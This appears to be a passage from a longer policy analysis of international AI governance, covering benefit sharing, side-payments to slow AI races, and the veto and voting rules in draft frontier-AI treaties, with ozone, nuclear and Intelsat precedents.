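The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, uses "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) finds three main reasons people support it. Some want to reduce poverty and spread economic growth. Others want more countries to be able to develop AI themselves and influence its direction. Leading states may also use it to win partners, gain markets for their companies, or persuade other governments to accept safety rules.

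These aims can conflict. A leading state that wants influence may prefer to sell access to its own models, whereas a country that wants independence would rather have chips and trained engineers. The options also differ in how easily the giver can stop providing them:

| What states could share | Examples | Can the giver stop later? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A share of AI profits or tax revenue | Yes, for future payments | Companies and governments may refuse to pay |
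| Use of models | Lower prices in poorer countries | Yes, if the models run on the giver's computers | Misuse and dependence |
| Computing power | Subsidised cloud services, shared data centers | Yes for cloud services, but hardly for delivered chips | Recipients may train dangerous models |
| Open models and training methods | Published weights, technical advice | No | Dangerous capabilities may spread |

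Another option is to share applications for specific purposes, such as medicine or farming. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, their summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest that defensive applications, such as cybersecurity tools, probably carry fewer risks than most. These would make good side-payments for a safety agreement, since the giver also gains if other countries can stop a cyberattack or detect a pandemic early.

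GovAI identifies five obstacles to sharing AI's benefits. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets already spread the benefits. Companies and governments may be unwilling to give up anything valuable. Wider access may increase the risks, and rivalry between states may limit what they will share. Powerful states may also use access to coerce the recipients.

The first obstacle matters especially for bargaining, because a state will not accept limits in return for something it can get without them. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries had already downloaded open models, and that the price of using advanced models was falling quickly. The most valuable offers would therefore be what remains scarce, such as large amounts of computing power or early access to the best models.

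### Paying other states not to build

Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments could make access to AI's benefits conditional on following safety rules. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal applies this idea to hardware. A leader in AI could also ask recipients to help prevent the spread of dangerous technology, for example by agreeing not to train models above a certain size, to protect model weights from theft, or to stop companies from re-exporting chips.

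Other proposals rely more on exclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify whether states enforce common AI standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This requirement closely resembles the ozone protocol's trade limits and would put the most pressure on other states if the United States and China both took part.

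In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study when a leader can prevent a dangerous race by sharing technology. The title refers to the nuclear bargain, in which states give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and can receive help with civilian nuclear technology in return. The leader in a technology race can similarly offer a lagging state some of the benefits it hoped to gain by racing.

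A simple example, separate from their model, shows why this might work. Suppose a laggard has a 10% chance of winning a lead worth 10, and trying would cost it 0.4. Racing is then worth 0.6 to the laggard, so it does better by staying out if the leader offers model access worth 1 in return. If the leader values the lead equally, it gains 1 by removing the laggard's chance of winning, and it can also spend more time on safety. Software access may cost the leader much less than it is worth to the laggard, so both can gain.

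This approach suits states that could build a frontier model but are unlikely to win a race. China would be much harder to buy off because it has a better chance of winning and would want a larger payment.

### Paying the leader to slow down

Side-payments can also go to the leading state. If it would rather race than accept limits, the states behind it can offer it concessions. In *Part III* of a report on AI chips with built-in devices that could verify or enforce an agreement, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model when a leader would join without such concessions.

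In their model, two states either accept an agreement or race. The agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe that harms both is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe and *q* is a state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, racing is worth *W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* to that state. It prefers the agreement if that is less than 1.

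As an example, Aarne and Petrie set *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%. They regard 1.5 as a compromise between states that want as many resources as possible and states that mainly want to keep what they have. For *p*, they start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They choose a higher figure because a race without coordination would be more dangerous and could lead to war.

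With these values, a state joins if its chance of winning is below about 74%. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a leader with an 80% chance might join under plausible assumptions. But that leader would refuse under the values in their example, because racing would be worth 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) and joining only 1. It would join if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39.

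Aarne and Petrie note that a laggard could make up the difference by offering concessions. The table extends their model with the assumption that the leader gains as much from a concession as the laggard loses. The leader has an 80% chance of winning and the laggard has a 20% chance.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the laggard | Result |
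|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Leader joins without a payment |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | Leader needs 0.08; laggard can pay up to 0.73 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | Leader needs 0.44; laggard can pay up to 0.64 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.16 | 0.54 | Leader needs 1.16; laggard can pay only 0.46 |

In the second case, a small concession is enough to make the leader join, but the leader could hold out for almost ten times as much. In the last case, no payment works. The agreement is worth 2 to the two states together, while racing is worth 2.7, so the laggard cannot compensate the leader and still come out ahead.

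The model probably understates how attractive racing is, because it scores losing to a rival the same as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, racing in the second case would be worth about 1.13 to the leader, so the leader would ask for more.

The leader's own estimate of the danger also matters more than researchers' estimates. In the second case, a government that thinks there is no risk of catastrophe values racing at 1.2 and needs a concession of 0.2. Convincing it that the risk is 17% would have the same effect as making that concession.

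It is less clear what the laggards could offer. China could accept a lower cap on computing power than the United States, or open its markets further to American companies. But an unequal cap might leave China permanently behind. If the two countries care mostly about their relative power, as in the earlier example of rivals A and D, a concession that satisfies one will alienate the other.

Smaller countries could contribute too, since they share the risks of a race, but each would prefer the others to pay. The ozone fund addressed this by basing contributions on the scale already used for the UN's budget, with a ceiling of 25% for any one country. States paying a leader to slow down would have to agree on a similar formula before they could make a credible offer.

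### When the payment helps the recipient race

A payment in AI technology may help the recipient build the models it has promised not to build. In the earlier example, the laggard accepted access worth 1 because racing was worth only 0.6. Suppose the laggard also learns enough from that access to raise its chance of winning from 10% to 25%. Racing is then worth 2.1, so the laggard does better by taking the technology and breaking its promise. Offering more of the same technology might make breaking the promise even more tempting.

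A leader can reduce this danger by keeping control of what it shares. It can let other countries use a model over the internet without giving them the weights, or provide computing power in data centers that it can inspect. Money is less directly useful for building models, though a government could spend it on chips or engineers.

The ozone fund faced much less of this problem because equipment for making refrigerators without CFCs does not help a country produce CFCs. An AI agreement could come closest to this by sharing products with narrow uses, such as diagnostic tools, but these may not be worth enough to persuade a government that wants its own frontier models.

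### Promises that lose their value

A leader might promise to share its profits or its best models after winning the race. If its lead becomes decisive, no one may be able to make it keep that promise. The laggard knows this, so it will give up little in return.

The laggard may also lose most of its bargaining power while it waits. With Aarne and Petrie's example values, racing is worth 0.27 to a laggard with a 20% chance of winning. After several years without frontier development, that chance might fall to 2%, making racing worth only 0.027. The leader could then cut its payments by 90%, and the laggard would still have no reason to return to the race.

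Payments can disappoint recipients even when the payer has no decisive lead. India hoped the ozone fund would provide about $2 billion for its phase-out but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995, according to *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995). India could at least cite the protocol's link between finance and compliance. A similar clause in an AI agreement would protect a lagging country only if that country could still resume development quickly.

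The leader and the laggards could limit the risk by exchanging benefits and restrictions in instalments, as in the earlier example. Laggards could also ask for assets that the leader cannot easily take back, such as chips in their own countries, but those assets could help them race.

Shares in AI companies might offer a compromise. Clare and colleagues mention a proposal for an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy such shares and distribute the dividends internationally. Recipients would then gain automatically if the companies did well. But shares would only partly solve the problem, because a government with a decisive lead could block the dividends or take over the companies.

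### Rewards for becoming a threat

Offering to pay states that stop building frontier models gives other states a reason to start. Even a government with little interest in AI might announce a large project or buy chips so that it could later ask for money to give them up.

Countries appear to have acted strategically before the ozone talks. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found evidence of a net increase in world CFC output before the 1987 agreement. A country that had produced more could hope for a higher baseline, the level from which negotiators would calculate its cuts.

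The London Amendment created a similar incentive for developing countries. It based their later limits on their average use of CFCs in 1995 to 1997, several years after the agreement, capped at 0.3 kilograms per person. A country below the cap could therefore increase its future allowance by using more CFCs in those years.

In 2013 the fund's committee agreed to give China up to $385 million to stop producing HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes that also damage the ozone layer, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). China also agreed to retire unused factory capacity. This removed a possible source of future production, but other governments could conclude that spare capacity is useful in negotiations.

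An AI agreement could discourage such behaviour by basing payments on the computing power each country had before the talks began. That would give the most money to countries that had already built large data centres and almost nothing to poor ones. A formula based on population and income would be fairer and would not reward threats, but it would cost more because it would also pay countries that were never likely to build a frontier model.

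### Access on someone else's terms

Many governments want AI's benefits partly to rely less on foreign companies. If they give up frontier development in return for access to American or Chinese models, they may become more dependent. The supplier could later raise prices, restrict what the models will do, or threaten to cut off access during an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues recognise that a leading state may welcome this influence, even though it defeats the purpose of sharing for countries that want independence.

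India raised much the same objection to the ozone treaty, because it worried about relying on chemicals made abroad. It accepted a weak promise of technology because the alternative was probably worse, and developing countries gained a say over the fund. A government deciding whether to depend on a foreign AI model has more at stake, since it may use the model in hospitals, banks and the army.

The supplier's power to withdraw access helps enforce an agreement, because without it a country could break the rules and keep the benefits. But if the supplier can withdraw access whenever it likes, a country that gave up its own programme in return for access cannot rely on keeping it.

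One solution is to let a joint committee decide when a country has broken the rules and should lose access. Like the ozone fund's committee, it could give suppliers and recipients equal numbers of seats and require a majority of each group. This would give recipients some protection against political pressure, though they might also shield one another from punishment. Suppliers would have to give up their power to cut off access on their own, which the United States used when it temporarily banned foreign access to two Anthropic models.

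## Who would hold a veto under draft frontier-AI treaties

A committee that decides when a country has broken an AI agreement needs its own voting rule. Researchers have drafted several. One would let other governments outvote the United States and China, another would give each of them a veto, and a third would let the United States decide most questions alone. The United States and China have not yet published a text from their talks, so these drafts are the most detailed guide to the choices governments would face.

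### A council of fifteen

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Governments would have to report runs above 10²² operations in advance.

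Article III of the draft would create an agency with an executive council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the parties would elect the other ten. Voting would be by "One Member, One Vote", so the permanent members would have no veto. Appointing or recalling the agency's director-general would take two-thirds of the votes, and all other decisions would take a majority.

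A majority could therefore order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where someone suspects a violation. If all 15 members voted, eight could send inspectors to a data center in China or the United States over that country's objection. The inspected government would still have to approve the inspectors. The agency would maintain lists of approved inspectors, which should make it harder for a government to reject every name at the last moment.

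Every party would have a veto over changes to the treaty itself. Under *Article XIV*, amendments need acceptance by all parties, "with no negative votes", so any member, however small, could stop the others from changing the voting rules.

Oddly, the draft also requires more council votes to exempt one activity from the training limits than to raise the limits for everyone. Exempting an activity such as medical technology takes two-thirds of the 15 members, so six can block it. Eight can approve a higher limit for everyone if the director-general proposes it. Supporters of a risky exemption might therefore find it easier to get the general limit raised.

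### A council of two

Two months later, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft with the same main training limits but a very different council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would start the council with only the United States and China, though it could expand. Under Article III, "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members." Each member also "has veto power over decisions by the CTB", the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and coordinate verification.

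Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect the fact that no AI agreement can work without these two countries. They also want changes to need approval from as few governments as possible, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. They expect consensus to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They leave the council's final membership to negotiation because they recognise that other powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests.

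Most other countries would have little influence. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore their recommendations, and its own amendments would take effect without anyone else's consent, contrary to the usual treaty rule.

The two powers would also each have a veto over training runs. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, in any member country, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could "withhold approval or require modifications." In the book's draft, by contrast, a developer could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency had asked for more time. A veto over each training run helps whoever wants to stop training, unlike a veto over new rules, which helps whoever wants to continue.

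Consensus causes the most trouble for enforcement. An accused member keeps its veto, so if the United States suspected that China had a secret data center, the council could not order a challenge inspection without China's vote. Scher and colleagues try to compensate by having each power run its own verification effort, using satellites and other intelligence. The technical body would have to give both countries all its information.

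Both drafts also let any party take "Protective Actions" against a dangerous AI project without the council's permission, so no council member could veto them beforehand. These actions are the most drastic measures in either treaty, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and are supposed to be a last resort. The council would review them afterwards, by majority in the book's draft and by consensus in the later one.

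### Signatures built into chips

Aarne and Petrie propose flexible hardware that would enforce some rules automatically. AI chips would accept a rule update only if it carried the right cryptographic signatures. In the basic version, a small group of named approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign.

The alternative is to require *k* votes out of *n*. Opponents then need *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block an update. For example, if an update needs 10 votes out of 15, five opponents still leave the ten supporters it needs, so blocking takes six. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.

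Major states would probably demand a place among the approvers, or enough votes to block a decision. Without that power, a state would risk others voting to slow down a type of chip that it used more than anyone else, or to force it to share its technology. The disadvantage of named approvers is that the one most willing to take risks would determine how strict the rules could be, as Underdal's law predicts. Smaller states could share a single signature, which would give them a collective veto.

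Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and chips without an update would lock. This would make a refusal to sign much more powerful than an ordinary veto, because an approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips might benefit from carrying out the threat.

Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules. With three approvers, two could still withhold an extension to put pressure on the third. If only one signature were required, a government could sign stricter rules in public, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in a hidden data center.

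Instead of locking, chips could also fall back on restrictive baseline rules that still allow small computations and perhaps models already approved as safe. Governments might then accept *k*-of-*n* voting more readily, because losing a vote would not shut down their hospitals' or companies' AI systems. But Aarne and Petrie think major states would still refuse to risk losing frontier research indefinitely, and the baseline would be hard to build into early versions.

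In Maggi and Morelli's model, outvoted states defect. Chips that enforced a decision would make defecting much harder, although a state could still tamper with the chips or manufacture unrestricted ones. Because defecting would be harder, a government would want to be more certain of its veto before it installed them.

### Votes in proportion to investment

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, is a precedent for weighted voting. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded it in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes because it used international telephone lines the most, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

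For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning at least some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%. If those three sided with the United States, the Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

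The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted partners, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. To get favourable rules quickly, it promised to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the project's permission to train frontier models outside it. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders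 would hold 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10%, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought explains that this arrangement is meant to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave daily management to the United States.

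They may have less influence than that. Companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just enough to make major decisions alone. Forethought's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty text in its appendix omits that condition, and a real treaty would need to restore it.

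The founders would have some protection outside the voting rules. All their leaders would have access to kill switches for the project's data centers, and the project would, if possible, encrypt its models so that using them required the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These checks would matter most if the project built AGI and the United States then tried to take over the project.

China could join and buy shares, but even if it bought all of the 23% available, it would fall short of the third needed to block a major decision. It might prefer to build a rival project. The Soviet Union set up a rival satellite system in 1971, but it was small and did Intelsat little harm. A rival frontier-AI project could defeat the main purpose of the agreement, so Intelsat is a better precedent for organising a group of allies than for restraining their competitors.

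### One warning under each rule

Suppose testers find that a model trained with 8 × 10²³ operations can help someone design a pathogen. The run was legal under a limit of 10²⁴. The director-general wants to halve the limit. The United States agrees, but China objects.

Both MIRI-linked drafts allow the director-general to lower the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval. Under the other rules, the limit changes only after a vote or a set of signatures.

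| Rule | Immediate effect | What a lasting change needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book's draft | Lower limit for 30 days | A majority of council members voting | Nobody |
| Scher and colleagues | Lower limit for 30 days | Consent of the United States and China | Either country |
| Named approvers | Old rules continue until they expire | Every approver's signature | Any approver |
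| 10 of 15 equal votes | Old rules continue until they expire | Ten votes | Nobody |
| Forethought's draft | None | A majority of votes by investment | The United States |
| Intelsat's rule for important decisions | None | The United States plus 12.5% | The United States |

In the book's draft, the council would seek consensus for up to 24 hours and then vote. If everyone voted, China would need seven other members to join it to defeat the change. The council could meet with only ten members present, and then six votes would be enough to keep the lower limit.

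Under the two-member council, China could restore the old limit after 30 days, but the American inspectors could still refuse to approve any run above 5 × 10²³ operations, even in China. The United States could thus impose the lower limit in practice, and China could retaliate by refusing to approve American runs. Neither draft has a rule on whether the director-general could reissue the emergency change on day 31, so a determined official might try to do so.

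With named approvers, China could refuse to sign the stricter rules, but the United States could then refuse to extend the old ones. If those two were the only approvers and an extension needed a majority, the chips would lock when the rules expired. China might accept the lower limit to avoid this, just as State 3 accepted stricter testing when the old rule was about to lapse. But carrying out the threat would hurt the United States more than China, because the United States has more chips.

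Forethought's draft has a higher starting limit of 10²⁷ operations, which the project could change over time. Such changes are not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could halve the limit without any other member's support. The other members together could not lower it if the United States objected, even if the dangerous model were American.

### The Baruch Plan and the test ban

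Governments also argued over vetoes at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch insisted that the Security Council's permanent members must not be able to block punishment: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

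The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy existing weapons, and it wanted to keep the veto. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union conducted its first nuclear test in 1949.

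The veto was one of several obstacles. The Soviet Union also disliked the inspections, was already working on its own bomb, and would have had to trust the United States to disarm later. But it had good reason to fear a majority vote, since most UN members then sided with the United States. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American study that Baruch drew on, thought the language about punishment would add nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly keep the Soviets from accepting it.

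Today, both leading AI powers could fear being outvoted. China could not count on a majority in a 15-member council, and the United States has already lost the General Assembly's vote on the AI panel.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the opposite danger, of giving too many states a veto. It takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations or related work. The drafters wanted to include every country able to build a bomb.

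India objected, partly because it was on the list, and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This got around India's veto over adoption, but India could still block the treaty's entry into force.

At the end of 2023, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations can already detect explosions, and few countries have tested since 1996, but members cannot request on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

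An AI treaty that required ratification by only the United States and China would be much more likely to enter into force than one that required it from 44 states. If each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, both would ratify about 90% of the time, but all 44 would do so only about 10% of the time. Negotiators may want to add every country with large data centers or an important chip factory. They could instead let willing states waive the ratification requirement and start without the others, as the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America did. A waiver would suit a duty to report incidents better than a cap on training.

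### Leaving instead of blocking

A state without a veto may still be willing to join if it can leave after losing an important vote. Suppose a government values an agreement at 5 if later decisions go its way and at 3 if others outvote it, while staying outside is worth 4. If it can leave freely, it can return to 4 by withdrawing, so joining carries little risk.

Now suppose a government must give up its AI chips when it leaves the agreement, which reduces the value of leaving to 2. Once it has joined, it will obey a decision it dislikes, because obeying is worth 3. But it will join only if it thinks the chance of being outvoted is below 50%. Strict exit rules make majority decisions more effective, but they also give governments a stronger reason to demand a veto at the start.

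Both MIRI-linked drafts set strict conditions for withdrawal. A country must give 12 months' notice, cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, and remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips before it leaves. Other states could still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. A small country might take that threat seriously. But the United States or China could probably keep its chips, and its departure would remove much of the agreement's value, so its threat to leave would work almost like a veto.

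Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. Finke reasons that an outsider might suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up with the members, but the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so this notice period would give members time to respond before losing their lead. The period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would prefer to have no withdrawal clause.

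Great powers have used withdrawal clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against new threats. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, one party's notice could end the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

States also need to decide when to loosen limits. Finke calls the test for loosening them a relaxation condition. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drafted these conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Governments would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

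The five-year limit reduces the danger that one cautious government will block relaxation forever. But if extension also requires everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume training can refuse and wait for the five years to end. The two MIRI-linked drafts have no expiry date, so they favour caution. In the later one, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely by refusing to relax them. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could approve the next phase if unanimity looks too difficult.

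A badly chosen condition for loosening a treaty's limits can create a hidden veto. If the limits loosen only after a period without AI incidents, someone who wants to keep them could cause an incident. If they loosen only after a particular country joins a global AI project, that country can keep them in force by staying out.

### Whether great powers need a veto

The history of international organisations suggests that great powers will demand a veto over security matters. According to Forethought, security organisations are more likely than others to use unanimity. The UN Security Council often does nothing because, when governments designed it, the most powerful insisted on vetoes and smaller ones insisted on a high voting threshold so that the powerful could not act alone.

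That experience also supports the objection to vetoes. A council that needs the consent of the United States and China could investigate almost any state except those two, which are the ones it most needs to watch.

Removing the veto over punishment would solve little of this problem. If 14 council members voted to punish the United States, they would still have no safe way to force it to stop a training run. They could impose sanctions, but they could also do that outside the treaty. A military strike on either power's data centers could start a nuclear war. The main deterrent would be the prospect of the other power resuming its own training in response, which it could do without the council's permission.

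But each power can respond this way only if it knows what the other is doing. A veto over inspections therefore does more damage than a veto over punishment, and it is the weakest part of Scher and colleagues' draft. Each power's own intelligence gathering would help, but a satellite image cannot show what a chip is computing.

The United States, Russia and China have already accepted inspections they cannot veto, at least on paper, by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. For a council of two, the equivalent rule would let either country order an inspection of the other, with an annual limit to prevent harassment. Both MIRI-linked drafts already limit inspections to 20 per country each year.

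Emergency limits could use a similar default. A lower limit could last for six months unless both powers agree to cancel it sooner, instead of lapsing after 30 days unless both approve it. Each power would give up the ability to end a temporary restriction alone but keep its veto over a permanent one.

A large weakness of the chemical weapons precedent is that no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The United States and China might accept such a rule for AI because they expect nobody to use it. A frontier-AI agreement would work better with routine inspections from the start, so that a visit to a data center would not amount to an accusation.
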